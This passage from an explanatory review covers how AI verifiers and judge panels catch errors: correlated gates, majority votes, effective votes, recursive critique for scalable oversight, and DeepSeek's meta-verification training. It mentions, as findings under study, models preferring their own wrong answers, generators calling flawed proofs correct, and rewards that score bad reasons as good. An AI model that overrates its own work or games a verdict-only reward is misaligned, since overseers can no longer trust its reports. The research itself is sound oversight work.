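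Difficulty doesn't fully explain why verifiers miss errors, though. Jin and colleagues compared a model's own errors with other models' errors on the same questions and still found a clear preference for its own. Zhou and colleagues found that difficult problems mainly made verifiers reject correct answers, with no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong ones. The verifiers often tried to solve the problem themselves, made a mistake, and rejected the correct answer because it differed from theirs. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

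The causes of the remaining overlap are less clear. A verifier may recognize its own style, but it may also accept an answer because it would have given the same one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them to correct alternatives. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency, which suggests that some of these errors come from too little checking rather than a fixed blind spot.

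The links between developers, architectures and errors suggest that shared training matters, but they don't prove it. A direct test would have to make one model less like another without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

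## What do more verifiers add?

Adding a verifier helps to the extent that it catches errors the existing ones miss. This benefit is easiest to calculate when the verifiers make independent errors and must all accept the work. Real verifiers share errors, so each new one usually adds less than the one before, and some groups of verifiers become less reliable as they grow.

### Independent gates

Aksu proves that the earlier rule for a single gate extends to a stack. With *k* independent gates of the same quality, the odds that accepted work is correct become

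(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (β/α)ᵏ.

On a logarithmic scale, every gate adds the same amount, log(β/α). Aksu calls this the Odds Law.

In Aksu's example, the generator is right 55% of the time and each gate has α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, so each gate multiplies the odds by 4. The last column, calculated from the same rates, shows the average number of attempts the generator needs before every gate accepts one.

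| Gates | Accepted work that is correct | Accepted work that is wrong | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 45% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 83.0% | 17% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 95.1% | 4.9% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.32% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 99.92% | 0.08% | 5.5 |

Each gate after the second cuts the share of wrong work to about a quarter of its previous level. Five gates together accept only 33% of correct outputs, so more attempts are needed. Five gates still reach 99.9% accuracy with about 33 calls to the generator and the verifiers. Aksu estimates that a majority vote among the generator's own answers would need about 1,400 calls.

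Long tasks need only a few more gates per part than short ones. If a task has *N* parts and should fail with probability at most δ, it is enough for each part to fail with probability at most δ/*N*, and the number of gates needed per part grows with the logarithm of *N*. For a task with 121 parts and a 1% limit on failure, each part would need seven of Aksu's gates in a row.

Gates are independent only if each one is as likely to catch an error the others missed as it is to catch any other error. This requires each gate to have evidence the others lack. Aksu proves that verifiers working from the same evidence cannot together be more reliable than the best possible decision from that evidence. Five models that read the timezone patch without running it may all miss a bug that one test run would expose.

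### Why later gates catch less

Aksu left open what happens when gates are partly correlated. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* answers this by giving each wrong output its own α, because some errors are more convincing than others.

Suppose there are 100 wrong outputs, and 25 of them are more convincing than the rest. Each gate has a 90% chance of accepting each convincing output and a 10% chance of accepting each of the other 75. The first gate lets through 30 on average, as it would if α were 0.3 for all of them. But the second gate receives only the errors that the first accepted, and 22.5 of those 30 are the convincing kind, so it lets through 21, where an independent gate would have let through 9. The third lets through about 18 of those 21.

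In general, a wrong output with its own rate α passes *k* gates with probability αᵏ. Averaged over all wrong outputs, this is E[αᵏ]. If the gates never reject correct work, the share of accepted work that is correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)E[αᵏ]).

Whenever α varies, two or more gates let through more errors than the Odds Law predicts, because E[αᵏ] is larger than (E[α])ᵏ for k ≥ 2.

The paper calculates this for a generator that is right half the time and gates with an average α of 0.3. It assumes that α follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It also assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong output. The table's second column shows how many of the errors that reach the last gate get past it.

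| Gates | Errors the last gate lets through | Accepted work that is correct | Odds Law prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

With five gates, 4.7% of accepted work is wrong, about 20 times the share the Odds Law predicts. With ten gates, the share is about 3,000 times the prediction. The actual and predicted shares match for a single gate, so a developer who tests one gate and extrapolates will not see the problem.

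Under the Odds Law, failures fall exponentially as gates are added. With the correlated gates here, they fall only as *k*⁻ᵇ, where *k* is the number of gates and *b* is larger when highly convincing errors are rarer. In this example *b* is about 1.63, and matching five independent gates would take 37 correlated ones.

Correlation can also justify adding more gates, even though each one is less effective. If a correct output is worth as much as 1,000 checks, the sixth independent gate is the last one worth adding in this example, whereas the fifteenth correlated gate is still worth adding because more errors remain.

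### A ceiling on reliability

Some errors may fool every gate. If a share *s* of wrong outputs always passes, E[αᵏ] never falls below *s*, and the share of accepted work that is correct cannot exceed

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

If half of the generator's outputs are correct and 5% of its errors pass every gate, adding gates can raise the share of accepted outputs that are correct to at most 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95.2%. If each gate independently accepts 30% of the other errors, five gates already bring that share to 95.0%, and all further gates together can add only 0.2 points.

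Shrinking the blind spot helps more than adding gates. If only 2.5% of errors fooled every gate, the ceiling would rise to 97.6%. With the original blind spot, a generator that was right 90% of the time would raise the ceiling to 99.4%, although its remaining errors may be harder to catch. In the earlier pipeline of 20 steps, each 95% reliable, a 5% blind spot limits success to about 95%, however many gates each step has.

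A developer can estimate the correlation by collecting the generator's wrong outputs and running the verifier on each one twice. If the verifier accepts 30% of them on a single run and 15.3% on both runs, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3.

The ceiling is much harder to estimate, because an error that always passes looks like one that nearly always passes. An error with α = 0.97 passes all of five checks 86% of the time, but all of 50 checks only 22% of the time. The paper simulated two sets of cases, one with a ceiling of 91% and one with no ceiling below 100%. The results were almost indistinguishable with five verdicts per case and clearly different only with 50.

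### When more gates do harm

Real gates also reject correct work, and some correct outputs are more likely to be rejected than others. An unusual but valid program, for example, may fail review repeatedly. If each correct output has its own acceptance probability β, the share that passes *k* gates is E[βᵏ]. Another gate then helps only if it is more likely to accept the remaining correct outputs than the remaining wrong ones.

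The next example keeps the same wrong outputs and gives correct outputs an average β of 0.67. The middle columns show how the last gate treats the outputs that reach it.

| Gates | Correct outputs the last gate accepts | Wrong outputs the last gate accepts | Accepted work that is correct | Odds Law prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 71% | 62% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
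| 5 | 75% | 74% | 78.7% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 81% | 86% | 75.1% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 87% | 92% | 62.3% | nearly 100% |

A single gate is more than twice as likely to accept correct work as wrong work, yet a stack of 20 is less reliable than one. Five gates work best. Only about 1% of correct outputs pass all 20, along with 0.6% of wrong ones.

Average rates therefore do not show whether a deep stack will help. After many gates, only outputs that are almost certain to pass each one survive, so the result depends on how common such outputs are among correct and wrong work. If they are rarer among correct outputs, as in this example, enough gates will always do harm, whereas more gates eventually help if they are rarer among wrong outputs. If they become rare at the same rate in both groups, reliability levels off.

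In a pipeline that retries after a rejection, false rejections lead to extra attempts, but a lower β also makes accepted work less reliable, as the earlier comparison of verifiers in a 20-step pipeline showed. The paper is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that the extra attempts are the only harm.

Without retries, each correct answer that a verifier rejects is lost. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used a model to filter patches from a coding agent that had one attempt at each problem. The filter rejected correct patches, which reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

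### Theorems and simulations

The formulas for correlated gates, the slowing gains, the ceiling and the condition for harm are theorems. They hold when, for any particular output, the gates' verdicts are independent and every gate has the same chance of accepting it. These assumptions fit repeated runs of one verifier fairly well, and perhaps a group of very similar models. With gates of different kinds, each gate would need its own acceptance rate for each output.

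The figures in the two tables follow from the theorems, but they depend on distributions of α and β chosen for illustration. The paper's experiments are all simulations. One generated 4,000 artificial cases with a correlation of 0.3 and fitted the model to eight verdicts on each. The fitted model predicted that 95.4% of the work accepted by five gates would be correct, and the true figure was 95.3%. This confirms that the estimation method works on data that satisfy the assumptions, but testing whether real verifiers satisfy them would require verdicts from real pipelines.

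### Majority votes can strengthen an error

A stack can also accept work when most of its verifiers do, which makes it less likely to reject correct work. If nine independent verdicts each accept a correct answer 95% of the time, all nine accept it only 63% of the time, but a majority almost always does. However, a majority also amplifies shared mistakes. If each verdict accepts an error 75% of the time, a majority of nine accepts it 95% of the time, while all nine accept it only 8% of the time.

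*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact condition for when adding verifiers to a vote makes accepted answers less reliable. If the generator can keep producing candidates, this happens when the larger vote raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

The paper tested this with existing verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a majority of nine calls accepted 95.5% of correct answers, compared with 93.1% for a single call. But it accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7%, a larger proportional increase. At least six of the eight judges had accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. With the extra calls, the share of problems the system got right changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

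Voting helped the same judges on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Voting over nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The system's success rate rose by 1.2 points when it chose among four candidate answers and by 4.8 points when it chose among 64.

Those gains don't account for the budget that the extra calls use. When each judge call counted as much toward the budget as a new candidate answer, making nine calls per candidate was never the best way to divide it. Nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best division on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. One call per candidate was close to the best on MATH-500 but 2.6 points below it on GPQA. The paper therefore recommends using a small set of labeled examples of the task to choose the number of calls.

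### How many votes is a panel worth?

The formula applied earlier to Xin's groups of answers, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), also gives the number of independent votes equivalent to a panel of *k* judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

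As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Five judges provided 90% as many effective votes as all nine.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, each at the same rates on easy, medium and hard items, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On three other tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a developer would need labeled examples to know which judge was best.

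Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence that a label was correct than it appeared. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of those labels would have been wrong.

Several obvious remedies failed. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Established methods that weight judges by their estimated accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Removing any one of six judges did improve the panel, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, improved it by 1.3 points.

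The human majority is a doubtful standard for the ambiguous items, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. All the tests asked judges to choose a label or a preferred answer, so the number could differ for reviews of code or long reports.

*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar number in a practical task. Seven models, each with three prompts, served as 21 judges. They checked whether product descriptions in four languages supported statements about details such as the type of handle on a suitcase. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so their 21 votes were worth about 2.6 independent ones.

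This panel still beat its best member, by 95.2% to 92.1%. The number of effective votes measures how much the panel's vote varies by chance, but accuracy also depends on persistent errors, which occur when most judges are wrong about the same case. Aksu proves that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases on which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right, so correlated judges can still do well if such cases are rare.

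The comparison also favored the panel. When most of its judges agreed with the original label, *SynthAVE* accepted that label as correct without a human check, so a single judge that disagreed was marked wrong. This applied to 89% of the items, and an expert who later reviewed 400 of them overturned 3% of the labels. None of the 100 unanimous verdicts in that sample needed correction, which suggests that unanimous verdicts were more reliable here than in the test with nine judges.

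### Extra rounds and extra critics

A second round of criticism checks the revised work, including any errors the first revision introduced. Zhang and colleagues tested extra rounds and extra critics in coding experiments on Terminal-Bench. When there were several critics, the agent received all their findings together and then revised its work. The costs include the agent, the critics and the revisions.

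| Review | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

The first round of review raised accuracy by 5.9 points, the second added another 2.9, and the third and fourth together added only 0.5. Four critics did about as well as four rounds and cost 19% less. The critics cost about $0.14 per run in both cases, but with four rounds the agent had to resume work repeatedly.

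Correlated verifiers would produce these diminishing returns, and every critic was the same model. But the returns could also have diminished because the remaining tasks were too hard for the agents to repair. Some of the gain from a second round may come from the extra work, since uninformative rejections also raised accuracy in this study. Each average comes from roughly 600 runs, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

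The effect also varied by agent. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% and lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. Kimi's drop amounts to about two runs, too few to show that the extra review did harm.

### Which verifier to add

Adding a check from a different model usually helps more than adding another run or prompt of the same one. In *SynthAVE*, judges based on the same model had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges based on different models. Three judges from three families, all with the same prompt, were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also found that adding models improved results more than repeating judgments from one model, whether the repeats used different prompts or more random sampling.

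How a system combines the verdicts also matters. In the same study, simple combinations of verifiers stopped improving as the number of candidate answers grew, while Weaver, the study's own method of combining scores, kept improving. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that Weaver's advantage depended on the task. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct for 86% to 93% of problems, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, it was correct for about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

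Using judges from different model families does not always make them much less correlated. In the panel of nine, the average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different families and 0.44 between judges from the same family. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different developers, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel's worth from 2.2 votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

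Adding a verifier that isn't a language model makes a larger difference than adding another model judge. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that a model judge combined with a layer of fixed rules was equivalent to about two independent checks, while two model judges were equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.4.

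## Is judging a critique easier than judging the work?

Adding more verifiers to judge the same work brings diminishing gains. In recursive verification, the next verifier instead judges the previous one's critique, which makes most sense if judging a critique is easier than judging the work. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it is, and that each further level is easier still. If so, people could judge critiques of critiques to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly.

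The proposal extends the belief that checking is easier than producing: a critique is also something produced, so checking it should be easier than writing it. Wen and colleagues give the example of a complex proof, which is hard to review from scratch, whereas a critique of it already identifies the key steps. They compare this to a company in which managers assess their subordinates' assessments rather than the details of the work.

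### Two answers, two critiques

The protocol starts with two answers to a multiple-choice question, each with its reasoning. A critic reads both, explains which reasoning is sound, and gives its own answer. A second-order critic reads the question, the two answers and two such critiques, then answers the question again. A third-order critic also reads two second-order critiques. Accuracy at every level is the share of questions answered correctly.

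Higher-order critiques take more work, so the researchers compared them with majority votes that took about the same effort. They counted each answer or critique as one unit. A critique takes three units in total (two answers and the critique itself), a second-order critique takes five, and a third-order critique takes seven. Five units are also enough for a majority vote among five answers, or among three critiques of the same two answers.

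### People judging people

In the first experiment, 32 people with bachelor's degrees worked through five tasks of 64 questions each, mostly from Chinese examinations. The table shows their accuracy.

| Task | One answer | Vote of five answers | One critique | Vote of three critiques | Second-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
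| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The researchers tested third-order critiques on two of the tasks. Accuracy rose to 93.8% on mathematics and 67.2% on English reading.

The evidence for the first level is fairly good. A single critique, which takes three units of effort, did about as well as a vote among five answers.

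The evidence for the second level is much weaker. Second-order critiques beat a vote of three critiques, which takes equal effort, by 4.0 points on mathematics, but by less than 0.2 on English reading and not at all on Chinese reading. The average margin over the five tasks is 1.6 points, or one question in 64. Third-order critiques beat the best vote requiring equal effort by 3.9 points on English reading and 2.6 on mathematics, which is two or three questions on each task. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

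Second-order critics did more than follow the majority. On mathematics, a majority vote of the two answers and two critiques they had read would have scored only 81.3%. But that vote is easy to beat, because it gives the original answers as much weight as the more accurate critiques.

Time is a more direct measure of ease. On Chinese reading, an answer took 17.8 minutes on average, a critique 13.9 and a second-order critique 10.3. On mathematics, all three took about 15 minutes. Participants also grew more confident at higher levels of critique, but seeing several people agree could raise confidence whether or not those people are right.

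### People judging AI

The second experiment used harder mathematics and English questions, on which the models did better than the participants. Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B wrote the answers and every critique except the last, which a person wrote.

| Task and model | Model's answer | Person's answer | Person's critique | Second-order | Third-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
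| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Reading the models' answers helped people a lot, partly because they could adopt an answer from a better solver. With the 72B model on English, people's scores rose from 34.4% to 67.2%, but the model alone scored 65.6%. A fairer test compares people with the model when both write the same kind of critique. People did better in six of eight such comparisons, by up to 7 points, so they usually added something of their own.

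Accuracy fell at the third-order critique in three of the four settings. If each setting had 64 questions, the drops were only one to three questions, so they don't prove that a third level does harm. They also don't support the idea that each level is easier than the last.

This experiment did not include a vote that used the same amount of effort. The researchers also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. The errors on questions it always got wrong matter most for oversight, and the model is unlikely to write a critique that exposes an error it makes every time.

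### AI judging AI

In the third experiment, models filled every role. On most of the questions, which covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and reading, critiques at any level did not reliably improve on the model's first answers.

Wen and colleagues then looked at harder questions, which a model answered correctly at least once in ten tries but less than 70% of the time. On these, a first critique raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-14B by 0.8 to 15 points, depending on the dataset. Some of this gain may not be real, because choosing questions by low scores also selects those on which the model scored low by chance. A second-order critique then lowered accuracy in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and never raised it by more than 0.8 points.

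The next table suggests why. It shows how often a first critic gave the right answer, depending on the two answers it had read.

| Answers the critic read | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One correct, one wrong | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 1.1% |

Qwen almost always went along with two right answers and almost never reached the right answer when both were wrong. When only one was right, its choice was little better than chance. Third-order critics did no better with two wrong inputs, reaching the right answer in 2.7% of cases for Gemma and 1.3% for Qwen.

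These rates limit what a critique can add. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, independently of the other, the critic is correct with probability

*p*²*a* + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *p*)²*w*,

where *a*, *s* and *w* are its accuracy when both answers are correct, when one is, and when neither is. A critic that copied agreed answers and tossed a coin on the rest would score exactly *p*. With Qwen's rates and *p* = 0.5, the result is 52.6%, so the critique adds less than 3 points.

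*RTLC* (2026) describes a critic that reads ten candidate judgments before deciding. It argues that a large enough pool of independent judgments almost always contains a correct one, so the critic's ability to choose the right one sets the limit. These two models had almost no such ability on split pairs.

### Was it the judging that became easier?

The experiments do not isolate the difficulty of judging a critique. Critics at every level answer the original question and see all the earlier material, so a second-order critic has the same task as a first critic but more information. Accuracy could rise because the critic pools several opinions, as a panel does, even if judging a critique is no easier than writing one. A direct test would compare how well people judge whether a particular critique is right with how well they judge the work itself in the same time.

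The multiple-choice format also helps, because the right answer is always on the list and a disagreement between two critics often narrows the choice to two options. Code patches and research reports don't come with a list of possible answers. No one in these experiments tried to mislead the critic, as a model debating another model might.

No independent group appears to have repeated the protocol, either with people or with models from 2025 and 2026. The results for AI judging AI come from small, older models, and stronger models might choose better between conflicting critiques. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025) reports that models can sort good judgments from bad ones, but it used only 350 judgments about answers from GPT-4o-mini.

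A partial test with a newer model is less favorable. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B check each step of many mathematics solutions, then trained smaller models on the checks. They scored these models on how well they handled both correct and faulty solutions. Training on one check per solution gave a score of 63.9. Using the majority verdict on each step from 16 checks raised the score to 67.5, the best result of any method tested.

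Those 16 checks take far more computation than one critique, so the comparison with critiques alone is unfair. But the researchers also tried adding a critique after the vote. They picked a check that agreed with the majority's overall verdict, then had Qwen3 criticize and revise it. This raised the score from 66.6 to 66.9 for models trained to give only verdicts, and lowered it from 65.0 to 63.7 for models trained to explain their verdicts. The critique added almost nothing to the vote, although the scores measure its value only indirectly.

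### One proposed error at a time

The best evidence that judging a critique can be easier comes from a narrower task. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking of mathematical proofs between a proposer and a validator. The proposer splits the solution into parts and looks for errors in each part and in the whole. The validator takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The validator is a meta-verifier, although it can still see the full problem and solution.

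Researchers had gpt-oss-120b judge both whole solutions and single proposed errors on research-level proofs. They measured how often it rated a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors. The gap may exaggerate the difference in difficulty, because the two scores cover different sets of cases and some invented errors may be easy to dismiss.

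The two-part method also did better than a vote of 16 verdicts on the whole solution when both judged the same solutions. With each method set to accept at least 95% of correct solutions, the vote accepted 62% of wrong solutions to university competition problems and the two-part method accepted 30%. On research-level proofs, the rates were 64% and 42%. Extra computation does not explain the advantage, because when both methods used about 128,000 tokens per competition solution, the vote rejected 41% of wrong solutions and the two-part method rejected 86%.

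With stronger models, the method found mistakes in all 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI that the researchers examined. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main results still held after the mistakes were corrected.

These results support the first half of the hypothesis for a critique that names one specific error. They don't test the second half, because nobody judged the validator's verdicts.

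### Knowing where to look

A good critique makes judging easier because the reader can check one specific point instead of searching for it. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the task is to find which of four statements doesn't fit a passage about traditional crafts. According to one answer, the passage mentions pottery for everyday meals, while option B mentions pottery for medicine. The reader only has to compare those two phrases.

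*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) builds this idea into its definition of a critique, which consists of a claim and a witness. A witness is evidence that lets a verifier with limited ability test the claim, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction between two lines. In the earlier coding experiment, the log line that broke the search pattern was a witness. A claim that the work contains no errors usually has no witness, so it is much harder to check.

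OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critiques.

A critique can be useful for locating an error even when its explanation is wrong. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked three data scientists to judge language models' critiques of agents that handled customer requests or analyzed data. They agreed with the strongest critic about the location of the error in about 88% of cases but accepted its explanation in only about 65%. Their judgments were fairly consistent, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They spent 20 to 30 minutes on each run.

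Some critiques are hard to check. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that judging one step can be as hard as solving the whole problem, even when a finished answer is easy to check. Its example is a logic circuit whose inputs must be set so that the output is "true". Anyone can test a complete setting by running the circuit. But if a critic says the first input is wrong, checking that claim requires knowing whether any setting of the remaining inputs would work, which is the original problem with one input fixed.

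Whether checking is easier than producing also varies by task. Lu and colleagues found that verification brought larger gains on Sudoku and logic problems than on matrix multiplication or factual questions, where the verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver. *Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for hard mathematics. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions, and the share they judged correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a verifier that approved every step would make the two shares equal.

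### What a critique leaves out

Errors that the critic never mentions limit how much a judge of its complaints can catch. Let *h* be the share of wrong outputs in which the critic names a real, disqualifying error, and *v* the share of those errors that the judge confirms. If the judge never rejects wrong work for a mistaken reason, the false-accept rate is

α = 1 − *hv*.

Suppose the critic finds a real error in 80% of wrong outputs and the judge confirms 90% of those errors. The pair then catches 72% of wrong outputs. A perfect judge would raise this to 80%, and adding more levels that only improve the judging could not raise it further.

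Nie and colleagues reached this limit on the *Hard2Verify* problems. Their method still accepted about 15% of wrong solutions, and training the validator did not help because the proposer had not found the remaining errors.

*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) found the same pattern in machine-written reviews of research papers. Revising the reviews reduced serious unjustified criticism by 7.4 percentage points but barely changed the share of real issues they covered (−0.3 points, 95% interval −1.1 to 0.5).

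An evaluation can also fail to count the errors a critic misses. Pisupati and colleagues asked their annotators to review only runs in which a model had flagged at least one error, because in the others they would have had to search for errors from scratch, which is slower. Their figures therefore measure only how often the critics' complaints were right.

A critique can also sway a judge who is free to look beyond it. In a study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper based on the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but they illustrate how a shared critique could make judges less independent. One of the four consulted the paper itself and warned that the critique might be biased.

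*Tampered ML* (2026) had leading models compare pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws and favored specific, conventional-sounding proposals even when the specific or conventional-sounding part contained the flaw. If models judge critiques the same way, they may prefer a detailed but false complaint to a vague but correct one.

People are also vulnerable to AI errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on items the AI got right, but did not significantly raise it on items the AI got wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

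Withholding the verdict may therefore keep the benefit of knowing where to look. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker handled the cases it was confident about and left 280 uncertain ones to people. Without help, people were right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Showing people the AI's explanation, confidence and label made them rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, raising the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. As participants gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

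## Can models be trained to check a checker?

Most of the models that judged critiques in the experiments so far had no special training for it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to judge another model's reviews of mathematical proofs. They introduced the term "meta-verification" for this.

They started with an ordinary verifier. Experts graded model-written proofs of competition problems, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier read each proof without a reference solution, listed any problems and gave its own score. If the expert's score was *s* and the verifier's was *s*′, the verifier earned

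R_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

This reward does not depend on the verifier's list of problems. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its last step is wrong. A verifier that gives it 0 for an imaginary error in the first step still earns the full reward. A generator that then revises the first step leaves the real error in place.

Models often give bad reasons for correct verdicts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, asked models which of two chatbot answers was better and compared their critiques with human ones. When the models chose the right answer, the critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only two options, a judge can often be right by luck. A reward based on verdicts cannot correct this. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), such a reward scored the worse of two explanations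 higher 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the score

Shao and colleagues next had experts grade the verifier's reports. A report earned 0 if all the problems it listed were invented and 0.5 if only some were. It earned 1 if every listed problem was real, the wording was accurate and the score fitted the problems. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these grades, and its grade became part of the verifier's reward:

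R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

R_format is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. The table applies the formula to a proof that has one fatal error and an expert score of 0.

| Verifier's report | Its score | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the real error and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only invented errors | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
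| Finds no errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the old reward, the first three reports would all have earned 1.

The average grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier gave those grades, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high grades from it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from reports that the meta-verifier wrongly approves. New grades from experts would have been better evidence.

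The improved verifier also trained on the expert-graded reports, so it could both verify work and check verification reports. Using one model for both is convenient, but the model may accept its own mistakes.

The researchers used the same idea to make the generator assess its own work more honestly. When they asked it to write and then assess a proof, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore based the generator's reward on the proof's score, weighted 0.76, and the quality of the self-assessment, weighted 0.24. A worthless proof with an accurate explanation of its flaws receives 0.24, while the same proof receives nothing if the generator calls it correct. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1.

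### Labels without experts

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and its proofs took experts longer to grade. Shao and colleagues automated the grading as follows:

1. The verifier reviews a proof *n* times independently.
2. The meta-verifier checks each review that reports problems *m* times. The review counts as valid if most of these checks confirm its findings.
3. The system looks at the reviews that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, the proof receives that score. If no review contains a confirmed problem, the proof receives 1. The system discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

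A made-up example shows why the meta-checks matter. Suppose a correct proof gets 16 independent reviews, each with a 5% chance of inventing a fatal error. There is a 56% chance that at least one review does so, so a system that took the lowest score would mislabel most correct proofs. If the meta-checks wrongly confirm one invented error in ten, the chance that any invented error survives falls to 7.7%. Requiring two valid reviews (*k* = 2) cuts the chance of a wrong label to 0.3%, and most of the remaining cases are sent to an expert or dropped from the data.

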